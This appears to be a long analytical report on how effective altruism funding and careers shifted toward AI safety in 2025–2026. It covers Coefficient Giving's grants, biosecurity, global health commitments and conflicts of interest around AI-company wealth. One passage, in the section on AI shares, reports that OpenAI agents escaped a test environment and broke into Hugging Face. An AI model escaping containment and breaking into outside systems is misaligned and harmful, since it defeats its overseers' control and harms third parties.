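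But the table understates AI's place in the organization, because Rethink Priorities also provides administration for outside projects, which pay fees for the service and don't appear in the core budget. It expected these projects to spend about $7.7 million in 2025, more than all its own areas combined. They include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Truthful AI. In 2026 it planned to take on new projects mainly to reduce risks from AI.

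The table also leaves out the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Rethink Priorities started and which was due to become independent in 2026. Rethink Priorities is therefore gaining an AI Strategy team as it loses a more established AI group, so the net increase in its AI work may be smaller than it appears from the two new programmes.

Teams in the older areas also planned work on AI. Global health researchers listed the effects of AI first among the topics they would study independently, and the animal welfare team asked for $30,000 to study whether AI will make alternatives to meat more competitive. These plans come from a fundraising appeal in late 2025, and some may never have been funded.

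### Did people move as well?

It is harder to show that staff left EA organizations for AI because timelines had shortened. MacAskill writes that most of EA's intellectual core seems to have "abandoned" it, and that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups at universities. These are his impressions, and he says he does not know the details of local groups. CEA reports reviving several university groups in 2025, including Stanford's.

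The best-known individual moves are imperfect examples of the turn toward AI. Karnofsky's move from Open Philanthropy to AI safety began two years before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy. Cotra was already forecasting AI before she went from Open Philanthropy to METR, so she stayed in the same field. MacAskill sees work on AI as what EA's principles recommend in a changing world, and disagrees with people who say he switched from EA to AI. Any count of people leaving EA depends on whether moving to AI work counts as leaving.

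Fourteen people left CEA in 2025. Zach and Oscar say that some thought they had better opportunities elsewhere, but that CEA endorsed most of the departures because the person was under-performing or their role no longer fit the strategy. They don't mention AI timelines. Two of CEA's most senior recruits came from organizations that work on other causes. Loic Watine, who runs EA Funds, came from Innovations for Poverty Action, and Rory Fenton, the director of strategy, came from an organization that works on technology for farm animals.

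There are better signs that research comparing causes has become scarce. MacAskill thinks very few people now work on finding new causes, because most are busy with the problems they have already chosen. Davis calls Rethink Priorities "one of the last organizations focused on cross-cause impact" and says that few funders support such work. Both have a reason to stress the shortage, since MacAskill wants more people to look for new causes and Davis was asking for money to fund comparisons between causes.

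Survey evidence also suggests that interest in cause-prioritization research fell, but that the decline began well before 2025. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, respondents to the 2024 EA Survey gave this research its lowest rating so far. Ratings for most causes had peaked around 2020, and those for climate change, mental health and nuclear security had also fallen to new lows. Only the ratings for AI risk and animal welfare had risen steadily. Rethink Priorities thinks these changes probably reflect both events in each field and wider events such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

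A shortage of this research makes it harder to check whether the turn toward AI is right. One question Davis hoped to answer with the $825,000 was whether AI timelines "trump everything".

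## How far did the money follow?

Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments to AI safety in 2025 and expected to nearly triple them in 2026. It also gave more to other causes, but AI's share of the total grew. Shorter timelines were one reason for the increase, and the other was the prospect of very large donations from people who own shares in AI companies. Critics doubt that a movement with such backers can hold those companies to account.

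### How much went to AI

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations to work on the problem), according to figures it published in September 2026. It was then on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

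Some recent commitments cover several years, including $68 million for Epoch AI over three years and more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two. Grantees will spend part of the 2026 money in 2027 and later, so the work will grow more gradually than the commitments.

The figures leave out AI policy. Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its policy work in Washington, but it gave no total for that work alongside the others. A rough upper limit for 2025 is $74 million, as explained below.

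The new figures may also be broader than older ones. In November 2025 Coefficient said its AI programme had given over $450 million since 2015, but the commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone add up to $519 million. The older count was probably either out of date or narrower, and combining the two in one series could exaggerate the growth.

### AI's share of the total

*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts Coefficient's total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion, up more than 50% from 2024. If the total was exactly $1 billion and the increase exactly 50%, Coefficient gave about $667 million in 2024, and AI's share of its giving rose from about 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, not counting policy.

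On the same assumptions, everything else grew from about $500 million to $650 million, a 30% increase. Biosecurity grew especially fast, but the rest still rose by about a quarter. That remainder includes AI policy, so growth in causes unrelated to AI could be somewhat smaller. Even so, these figures show no sign that Coefficient cut its total spending on other work to pay for its AI grants in 2025.

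The share for 2026 is harder to work out, but the total will probably be well above $2 billion, with AI's share a little under half. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported in early September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion, which would make AI about half. However, over $1 billion for AI, the $1 billion promised to GiveWell's recommendations and the biosecurity grants already made add up to at least $2.15 billion, before any animal welfare or scientific research. Berger also told Smith that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as in 2025.

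### Why the published counts differ

The socialist magazine Jacobin reported very different numbers in *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), drawn from a public database of EA grants. According to the article, Coefficient made about $840 million in grants in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk" and about $150 million to global health and development.

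| Count for 2025 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's own total | Over $1 billion | All causes, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures |
| Coefficient's AI figure | $351 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, without policy |
| Database total | About $840 million | Coefficient's grants, as listed in the database |
| Database, long-term risk | About $490 million | Mostly AI safety, but also other long-term and existential risks |
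| Database, global health | About $150 million | Grants labelled global health and development |

The database total is at least $160 million lower than Coefficient's own, possibly because the database misses much of the $200 million from other donors. Without that money, Coefficient's total would be about $800 million, close to the database figure. Coefficient may also publish some grants months after making them, or date them differently. Neither Coefficient nor Jacobin explains the gap, so it is safest to treat the database as incomplete.

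The shares are uncertain because $160 million is missing from the database. Long-term risk accounts for 58% of the recorded money and global health for 18%. If the missing money all went to long-term risk, its share of Coefficient's $1 billion would be 65%. If none of it did, the share would be 49%. Global health's share likewise lies between 15% and 31%. It might be higher on a broader definition, since Coefficient also pays for research on diseases of the global poor, such as malaria vaccines, and those grants could be listed under science.

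The two sets of figures together give a rough upper limit on AI policy grants. Subtracting $351 million for AI and $65 million for biosecurity from the $490 million leaves $74 million for AI policy and all other long-term grants. If all of that went to AI policy, Coefficient's AI total would be about $425 million, or 42% of its giving. The true figure is probably lower, because the $74 million may also include general community building, but it could be higher if the database omits policy grants.

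Jacobin is right that long-term risk received much more than global health in 2025, and that most of this money was for AI. However, it published the article in late November 2026, after Coefficient had announced its much larger commitment to GiveWell. A reader who saw only the 2025 figures would not know that global health funding was also growing quickly.

Coefficient also supplies only part of EA funding. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile opinion piece, counts $1.25 billion from six EA-aligned grantmakers in 2025. If Coefficient is one of the six, it supplied between two-thirds and four-fifths of that money, depending on which of its totals is right.

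### Why Coefficient sped up

In September 2026, Coefficient gave shorter timelines as one of two reasons its AI work was urgent. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking had come to expect transformative AI sooner because of faster progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, the revenue of AI companies, and daily experience using the models.

The other reason was that many new donors might soon arrive. Organizations need time to hire people and make plans, so a grant made now can prepare them to use later money well. On this view, a dollar given today is worth more than a dollar given in two years, even if AGI is much further away than that.

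Short timelines mainly favour AI, whereas a wave of donors is a reason to spend faster on anything those donors might support. Coefficient has done so in global health and farm animal welfare too. Budiman (2026), writing for Coefficient in *Request for Proposals*, says it is increasing its giving "primarily" to prepare for the new money. It is also doing so because Tuna and Moskovitz want to give faster, which Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, says has long been their preference.

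So shorter timelines probably explain the shift toward AI better than they explain the overall increase. They may not explain the whole shift, because new donors from AI companies are likely to be especially interested in AI, and the head of AI grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even on long timelines.

### Larger grants and faster decisions

Coefficient has made most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks since the start of 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is almost as large as Coefficient's AI total for 2024. Coefficient has also encouraged existing grantees to ask for more, including money for computing power and competitive salaries.

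Decisions are also faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, received an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

If a good project doesn't exist yet, Coefficient may try to create it. Through Project Tailwind, it looks for people who could found ambitious AI safety organizations. It thinks many staff at AI companies could do more good by founding one.

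In 2025 Claire Zabel set up a team at Coefficient to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across shorter and longer timelines. This division is in line with Forethought's suggestion that not everyone should plan for the earliest scenario. But Coefficient's account of the new team doesn't include its budget, so it is hard to tell how much of Coefficient's money depends on AI arriving early.

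Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on further growth. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people in the world worked in AI safety grantmaking. If they gave away $1 billion a year between them, each would be responsible for about $17–33 million. With so few people making decisions, and each decision needing fewer approvals, a mistaken idea about what AI safety needs could spread through much of the field. Waiting has drawbacks too, especially if timelines are short, and spending six months on an obviously good project may not improve the decision much.

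### Where the new money would come from

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at that price. Employees can also pledge shares, and Anthropic matches what they give with shares of its own. *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that about half of employees take part.

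The new fund is separate from these pledges. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and its board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rose by half, the fund's stake could grow from 5% to 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, making the stake worth 2.1 times as much.

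Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to the public good in one of these ways. Those shares would be worth $300 billion at the listing price. If the 20% includes the founders' pledges, the pledges account for about 7.5% of the company, the fund for 5%, and employees and matching for the remaining 7.5% or so.

OpenAI is the other large source. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they spent 10% a year, they would give away $37 billion. Alexander Berger rounds this to $400 billion and $40 billion a year. The annual figure is about five times what the Gates Foundation spends and roughly the size of the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid, but it would add less than 10% to total charitable giving in the US.

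Berger has endorsed these numbers only as orders of magnitude. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation held in July, Berger pointed out that they depend on the valuations of two volatile companies and on an unusually high rate of spending. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, thought they might be far too high. In earlier waves of new wealth, Reich said, rich people gave away only about 1–1.5% a year. US private foundations typically pay out 5%. The effect of these assumptions is easy to see:

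| Philanthropic assets | 1.5% given each year | 5% given each year | 10% given each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion (valuations halve) | $3 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| $400 billion (Berger's estimate) | $6 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| $800 billion (valuations double) | $12 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |

Reich is particularly worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, far more than foundations. Reich accepted that this average was roughly right, but said many accounts could still pay out nothing for years. Young employees with no time to plan their giving might well leave their money in such an account.

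Reich noted that people who expect AGI within ten years have a strong reason to give quickly. Charities may have less use for the money after AGI if it brings abundance, and the money is most useful beforehand if AGI could bring catastrophe. A donor's timeline could therefore affect how quickly they give as much as it affects which causes they choose.

The donors also may not keep their word. Stock (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism’s big payday* that utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that spending on their own comfort serves the general good. But the founders made their promises publicly, which makes them somewhat harder to abandon quietly. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so there will be little evidence either way before then.

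Even if the full $40 billion arrives, much of it won't go to AI safety. Roughly half of the assets belong to the OpenAI Foundation, whose priorities include research on disease. Anthropic's first example of a use for its fund is helping workers whose jobs are affected by AI. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of organizations like Coefficient. The field could still grow greatly, since 5% of $40 billion would be $2 billion, about twice Coefficient's expected AI commitments for 2026.

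### Why a fall in AI shares would hurt AI safety

The same wealth would make AI safety organizations dependent on the companies they study. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) makes this point about Redwood Research. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR. Redwood could do this because it had received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025.

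That money came mostly from a fortune made at Facebook. Much of the next wave would come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If a donor has promised 80% of a shareholding and the shares lose half their value, the promised donation is worth half as much, and the donor would have to give away twice as large a fraction of it each year to keep grants at the same level. Employees who can't sell yet have no way to protect their donations against such a fall.

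In 2022, a fall in Meta's shares led Open Philanthropy to raise its funding bar for global health. AI safety would be more exposed than global health was if most of its donors held shares in the same two companies, because a fall in those shares would affect all of them at once. Organizations that had hired staff expecting the new money would then have to compete for much less of it.

A collapse in AI shares would still differ from the collapse of FTX. Charities would lose future grants, but a person quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* observes that nobody would take back money that employees had earned legitimately and already given away.

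TNW argues that funding would shrink just when the case for checking AI companies became stronger. Whether that is true depends on why the shares fell. If a serious accident or reckless competition caused the fall, AI safety organizations would lose money when they most needed it. But if AI had turned out to be less powerful than investors hoped, money for AI safety would matter less because there would be less danger. The link to share prices is even useful in that case, since the field has the most money when AI is advancing fastest. Grants that cover two or three years, or donors who sell some shares early and hold the cash, would help in the more worrying case of an accident or reckless competition.

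### The conflict-of-interest objection

A deeper objection is that people who profit from AI companies should not fund the organizations that scrutinize those companies. EA identified AI as a leading cause, which encouraged some of its members to work at AI companies. Some of those companies became extremely valuable, making their employees rich. These employees can now give to organizations in the same movement, including ones that evaluate AI systems or advise governments on regulation.

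None of this requires bad faith. A researcher might worry that criticizing Anthropic would make the next grant harder to get. A donor might sincerely oppose a ban on developing more powerful AI without noticing how much the ban would cost them.

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Williams (2026) argues that EA is now too entangled with the AI industry to restrain it, and too willing to let AI systems take charge of the future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. The first complaint is partly about money, and changing who funds whom could address it. The second is about values, because even if EA cut every financial tie to the industry, some of its members would still think that a future shaped largely by AI might be a good one.

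Jacobin argues that EA has become a way of paying its own members. It says AI safety funding supports a growing number of conferences, think tanks and fellowships for a small community around the technology industry. It also argues that AI safety no longer meets EA's own criteria. In its view, AI safety isn't tractable, because nobody has a robust technical plan for making AI safe, and it isn't neglected, because Anthropic alone is worth $1.5 trillion.

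The point about neglectedness depends on confusing the AI industry with AI safety. Investors pay for Anthropic's expected profits, and only part of the company's spending goes to safety. The oil industry is also enormous, but that doesn't mean enough people work on preventing oil spills. The lack of a complete plan is more worrying, though a problem can be tractable without one if extra work reduces the risk somewhat.

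Jacobin's stronger argument is that safety research often makes AI more capable. Its example is training models on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety and which also improved performance. If a grant both reduces risk and speeds up AI, its net effect is much harder to judge, and people with shares in AI companies may be too ready to assume it is positive.

The figures Jacobin cites don't show whether EA mostly funds itself, because they cover which causes received money but not who the recipients were or whether better candidates went unfunded. Tsimerman's institute, for instance, is meant to bring in mathematicians who don't already work on AI safety. Berger says many of Coefficient's staff come from outside EA, but acknowledges that it funds much of the movement's infrastructure. A better test would compare how often applicants of similar quality, with and without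 links to EA, receive funding.

The clearest potential conflict of interest involves Coefficient's main donors. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the stake was expected to be worth billions when the company went public. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, whose accident Redwood investigated with Coefficient's money. There is no sign that the stake affected the investigation, but a critic of the findings could easily bring it up.

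Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to distance themselves from the investment. Moskovitz has worried publicly that Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too fast. A spokesperson said the couple moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit's name has not been disclosed. If it still holds the shares, its budget for any future AI safety grants would depend on Anthropic's success, even though the couple's own wealth would not.

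Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between the two companies. More broadly, Berger argues that somebody has to pay for this work. Governments move slowly, their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Philanthropists can fund research and train experts whom regulators later hire. This is a good argument for philanthropic funding, but it would be stronger if more of the money came from people with no stake in AI companies.

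Coefficient sometimes supports AI safety and biosecurity work by investing in for-profit companies. In October 2026 it announced that its standard practice will now be to donate any shares it receives from these investments immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies bednets. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the purpose is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies.

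This works well for the investments it covers. A malaria charity has no role in AI policy, so it can profit from an AI company without raising suspicions of biased advice on AI. Successful investments in AI safety will also pay for bednets, though probably not for some years. Coefficient Giving can choose other recipients later, but they would need to have as little influence over AI to avoid the same suspicions.

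But the rule doesn't apply to the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away, or to those that future donors will bring. If Anthropic's employees become major donors to AI safety, Coefficient could own no AI shares and still depend on people who do. Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares before they give, or by making long grants that they can't withdraw when a grantee criticizes their employer. Grantees could refuse money from anyone with a stake in a company they investigate, but few could easily replace it.

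## What happened to biosecurity?

Biosecurity is work to prevent dangerous disease outbreaks and to protect people when prevention fails. It received far more money as EA organizations turned toward AI, and 80,000 Hours kept recommending biosecurity jobs at every level. But 80,000 Hours mostly stopped researching biosecurity careers unrelated to AI, and people in the field came to justify their work more by the threat of AI-assisted attacks than by that of natural pandemics.

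### Grants

Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. When Coefficient Giving (2026) invited proposals that spring, its biosecurity team expected to give only a little over $100 million in the whole year.

Biosecurity roughly kept pace with AI. Coefficient's biosecurity grants equaled about 18% of its AI grants in 2024 and 19% in 2025. Assuming AI grants reach the expected $1 billion in 2026, the figure will be 15% if Coefficient makes no more biosecurity grants that year, or about 22% if it continues at the rate of the first eight months. Biosecurity grew much faster than most causes outside AI, but it was still only around 6.5% of Coefficient's total in 2025.

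The grants that account for the increase are harder to identify. In its September announcement, Coefficient named four recipients of large AI grants but none of biosecurity grants. Some of the unusually large grants it made in 2026 may be for biosecurity. Earlier grants were often much smaller. Open Philanthropy's list includes $3.43 million for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material from sources such as wastewater, and $450,000 for the Pandemic Center at Brown University. Reaching $150 million would take more than 40 grants the size of SecureBio's.

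In the same list, a $2.32 million grant to Global Shield is classified under AI, although the group campaigns on catastrophic risks in general. Some money that helps biosecurity may therefore be counted as AI money, and vice versa.

Coefficient's request for proposals names several organizations it had already supported, without giving amounts:

- ProEquip works on stockpiling respirators for people who keep critical infrastructure running.
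- Blueprint Biosecurity develops ways to stop diseases from spreading, including protective equipment, disinfecting vapours and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs in occupied rooms.
- The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund works with leading scientists on a response to the risk of mirror bacteria.

Protective equipment is the most visible part of this work, but Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that most of its budget was for prevention, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and building safeguards into AI models. He thought that protective measures might absorb much more money later, partly from other philanthropists.

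### Career advice

The 80,000 Hours job board still lists biosecurity roles at every level, but since March 2025 the organization has planned to focus its biosecurity advice on how to make the field go well in a world with transformative AI. It plans to do little or no research on careers outside that overlap, and suggested that somebody else could start an organization to advise on them.

Nobody seems to have founded an organization devoted to this. The closest thing is a programme at Successif, a career advice organization. In August 2026, Successif advertised on the EA website's *Opportunities Board* for a full-time biosecurity adviser to guide mid-career and senior professionals into the field, track what employers need and introduce suitable candidates to them. This is close to what 80,000 Hours had suggested, but it came almost a year and a half later and doesn't cover students or recent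 graduates.

Probably Good does advise people earlier in their careers. By April 2025 it had invited anyone interested in biosecurity to apply for individual advice, as part of a focus on the field for about two months. That helped, but biosecurity is one of many fields it covers.

People who have already decided to enter the field have more support. In *Announcing the Oxford Biosecurity Group Talent Database*, Lin BL (2026) invited people who want to lead projects or start organizations to join a list and meet one another. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on catastrophic risks, teaches a biosecurity course and gives small grants to founders. Coefficient pays for career changes. Outside EA, the Brown Pandemic Center's *Backed by an Award from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation* (2026) announced a new group of fellows for a programme on reducing biological threats in Africa.

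None of these replaces the careful comparisons of careers that 80,000 Hours used to publish. Losing those comparisons matters more because biosecurity is short of people. Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2025 that fewer than 100 people worked full time on strategies for the worst biological catastrophes, and Coefficient says that AI safety and biosecurity both have more promising projects than people to run them.

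### How the case for the field changed

The older case for biosecurity work didn't depend on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* describes global biological catastrophes as both humanitarian disasters and threats to humanity's long-term future. It calls the problem only "somewhat neglected" because governments and others were already spending billions of dollars a year on it, which it counts as about $1 billion after adjusting for how well the money was targeted. It expects steady progress from many small improvements, but no easy solution.

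AI is central to the newer case. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, written for BlueDot, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue that AI could give small groups abilities that only state weapons programmes used to have. They rank engineered threats above natural ones because AI would let more people attempt an attack, and because an engineered pathogen might be worse than anything that evolves naturally. They also think AI will help attackers sooner than defenders, because software can improve within months while stockpiles and ventilation systems take years to build.

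Coefficient makes a similar argument and adds that advanced AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to cause harm. It treats mirror bacteria as a separate danger because well-intentioned scientists could create them without help from AI.

If more people can attempt an attack, it becomes less likely that prevention will stop every one of them. That makes it more important to have defences that work whatever the pathogen is and whoever made it. Snyder-Beattie groups these into "four pillars":

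- Personal protective equipment, mainly good respirators
- Buildings with air clean enough for people to take their respirators off
- Detection systems that notice an outbreak early
- Medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs

The first three are mostly meant to keep society running until the medical countermeasures are ready. Some are simple, such as the reusable respirators that Snyder-Beattie recommends, which can last 20 years in storage and then six months in daily use without new filters. Each one lets through about 1% of particles. If two people meet wearing respirators that also filter the air they breathe out, only about 1% of 1%, or one particle in 10,000, gets from one person to the other. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles. The calculation assumes that the respirators fit and that people keep them on, which is hard to guarantee for months at a time.

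Snyder-Beattie accepts that attackers can spend far less than defenders. After the attacks of September 2001, the US spent over $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, and an attack could cost perhaps a thousandth of that. But walls and filters, unlike a vaccine, work against almost anything in the air rather than a single disease. On this view, biological weapons differ from nuclear weapons, because for a long time almost no amount of spending could have protected a city from a nuclear attack.

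Respirators are also a good investment if nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Snyder-Beattie wanted to put the four pillars in place in about two and a half years, partly because of AI. A stockpile finished in that time would be useful on most short timelines and, with its 20-year shelf life, on many long ones. New vaccines and drugs would probably take longer to become useful.

How much more urgent this is depends on how much AI helps in practice, which is still uncertain. Scharfman and Strahle point out that AI models now outperform experts on tests of laboratory problem-solving. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and Snyder-Beattie notes that an attacker would still need physical materials, which suppliers can refuse to sell. The Hewlett Foundation has given researchers $3.4 million to study how well AI test scores predict what people can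 do in a real laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

Even if that research produced a disappointing result, there would still be a case for hurrying. Snyder-Beattie argues that even a 10% chance of AI speeding up weapons development would be reason enough.

### Would biosecurity be worth funding without AI?

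Snyder-Beattie argues for biosecurity without relying on AI making biological attacks easier. The argument starts from a rough estimate that a biological catastrophe has a 1–3% chance of threatening human survival. Even if someone thinks AI has a 30% chance of causing extinction, Snyder-Beattie argues, biosecurity can compete because it is more neglected and more tractable. Snyder-Beattie describes it as at most about ten times less important than AI, which is slightly generous, since 30% is 10 to 30 times as large as 1–3%.

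The comparison still comes out fairly even once the number of people is included. Suppose that returns diminish in the way Coefficient usually assumes, so that one more person's contribution is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the number of people already working on it. With 100 people in biosecurity and 3,000 in AI safety:

- Biosecurity: 1–3% ÷ 100 = 0.01–0.03 percentage points of risk per person
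- AI safety: 30% ÷ 3,000 = 0.01 percentage points of risk per person

If only 1,100 people work on AI safety, its figure rises to about 0.027, near the top of the range for biosecurity. These numbers are far too rough to show which field is better, and the two risks overlap because an AI system could use a biological weapon. But they are some evidence that someone with a suitable background could reasonably choose biosecurity while accepting a high estimate of the risk from AI.

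Ordinary pandemics add to this case. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 has about an even chance of occurring within 25 years. If the risk is the same every year, that implies about a 24% chance over the next ten years. Respirators and clean air would help in such a pandemic even if nobody ever used AI to make a weapon.

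Work on mirror bacteria is another example. Many of the scientists who once hoped to create them now oppose doing so, and Snyder-Beattie guesses that this has cut the risk by half to three-quarters. That guess may be too optimistic, and AI could later make the bacteria easier to create. Still, one of the field's largest successes came mainly from scientists persuading one another and had little to do with progress in AI.

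### What fits the AI case poorly

The clearest decline is in work on particular natural diseases. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants included $3.55 million to KU Leuven, a Belgian university, for research on influenza antivirals. Three others, totaling about $3 million, mostly funded the development of drugs against henipaviruses, a group of animal viruses that can infect people.

Projects like these would struggle to get funding under the biosecurity team's 2026 priorities. Its request for proposals focuses on engineered threats and places medical countermeasures outside the core. The team is mainly interested in countermeasures that work against many pathogens or that developers can quickly adapt, and a drug for a single family of viruses might not qualify. Coefficient may still fund such research, since some of the older grants came under its scientific research programme, which has separate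 priorities.

The team also puts far-UVC, rapid diagnostics and new detection methods outside its core priorities, although detection is one of the four pillars. It will still consider exceptional proposals, and it wants to fund people who press governments to pay for detection. The largest EA funder therefore hasn't prioritised every kind of defence, despite the argument that AI makes them all more urgent.

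AI is only part of the reason for the focus on extreme engineered threats. Snyder-Beattie entered biosecurity years ago because few people in the field were thinking about the very worst outcomes. At the time, nearly all his colleagues at an Oxford institute were working on AI. A funder trying to prevent those outcomes would prioritise extreme engineered threats over influenza even if AI had stopped improving. The connection to AI probably strengthened an existing preference.

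Natural outbreaks also have much larger funders. In February 2026 the Pandemic Fund (2026), which helps countries prepare for pandemics, allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects, more than three times what Coefficient had given to biosecurity by September of that year. The health charity Wellcome is funding better surveillance of climate-sensitive infectious diseases, according to the Brown Pandemic Center's *Global Charitable Foundation Wellcome Awards Grant to Pandemic Center for Groundbreaking Work* (2026). By EA's test of neglectedness, it makes sense for Coefficient to concentrate on threats that these funders mostly don't address.

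Biosecurity seems to have gained more than it lost. Its grants grew fivefold in two years, though some of that growth probably came from the prospect of new donors, which led Coefficient to give more to most causes. But biosecurity also became more dependent on one funder's view of AI. If Coefficient came to think that AI was less dangerous, the case for funding respirators and clean air would still be strong, but tests of AI models and safeguards against their misuse would be much harder to justify.

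## What happened to global health?

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours, EA's best-known career service, stopped listing senior jobs in global health. Coefficient Giving, EA's largest funder, was meanwhile promising the cause more money than ever before. That same month it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and in November it promised another $3.5 billion for the next two years. The two decisions can be reconciled, because someone who thinks AI will soon change the world may want people to leave a cause and donors to spend that cause's money faster.

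### The commitments to GiveWell

| Announced | Coefficient's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | $300 million over three years |
| December 2025 | $175 million for 2026 |
| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026, replacing the $175 million |
| November 2026 | $1.5 billion for 2027, plus $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028 |

In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient expected GiveWell's recommendations to make up a little over 10% of its giving in 2026. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it raised the amount to almost as much as it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous ten years.

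Coefficient has not yet granted most of this money. By 30 November it had funded 30 of GiveWell's 2026 recommendations, worth about $373 million, according to Reid. More than $600 million of the year's allocation remained. In December 2025 Coefficient had doubted that GiveWell could use $175 million within the year, so GiveWell has moved faster than Coefficient expected, but the commitments have grown much faster still.

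The biggest grant went to the Against Malaria Foundation for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving supplied $212 million and GiveWell $64 million (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Together they will pay for about 90 million nets between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell estimates that this will prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death prevented. Without the grant, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no funding for the next round of campaigns. Other recommended grants are much smaller, such as $10.2 million to add iron to wheat flour in India, which costs about 17 cents a year per person reached.

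Malaria will also receive most of the new money after 2026. It killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, more than in 2015, although the tools for preventing it are cheap. GiveWell is starting by partnering with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. *Global Fund and GiveWell Join Forces to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (Global Fund, 2026) puts the first payment at $55 million. GiveWell will also give up to $214 million for malaria vaccines, according to the international vaccine alliance Gavi (2026). Coefficient used to make grants itself on GiveWell's advice, but it will hand the malaria money to GiveWell to distribute.

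GiveWell was already growing before the July announcement. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, and it expects the 2026 total to approach or pass $1 billion, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). GiveWell (2026) also reports $427 million for its 2025 accounting year, which runs from February to January. It raised $616 million in that accounting year, 49% more than the year before. Some of the difference between funds raised and granted will have gone to running costs or later grants, but it suggests that money was not the only limit on GiveWell's work.

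### Why Coefficient decided to spend sooner

In July, Coefficient gave most weight to the money it expects from Good Ventures and other donors, including people made rich by AI companies. Once those donors fund many of the best global health programmes, an extra dollar will have to go to something less cost-effective than it could fund now. Grants made now also give charities time to grow before larger sums arrive.

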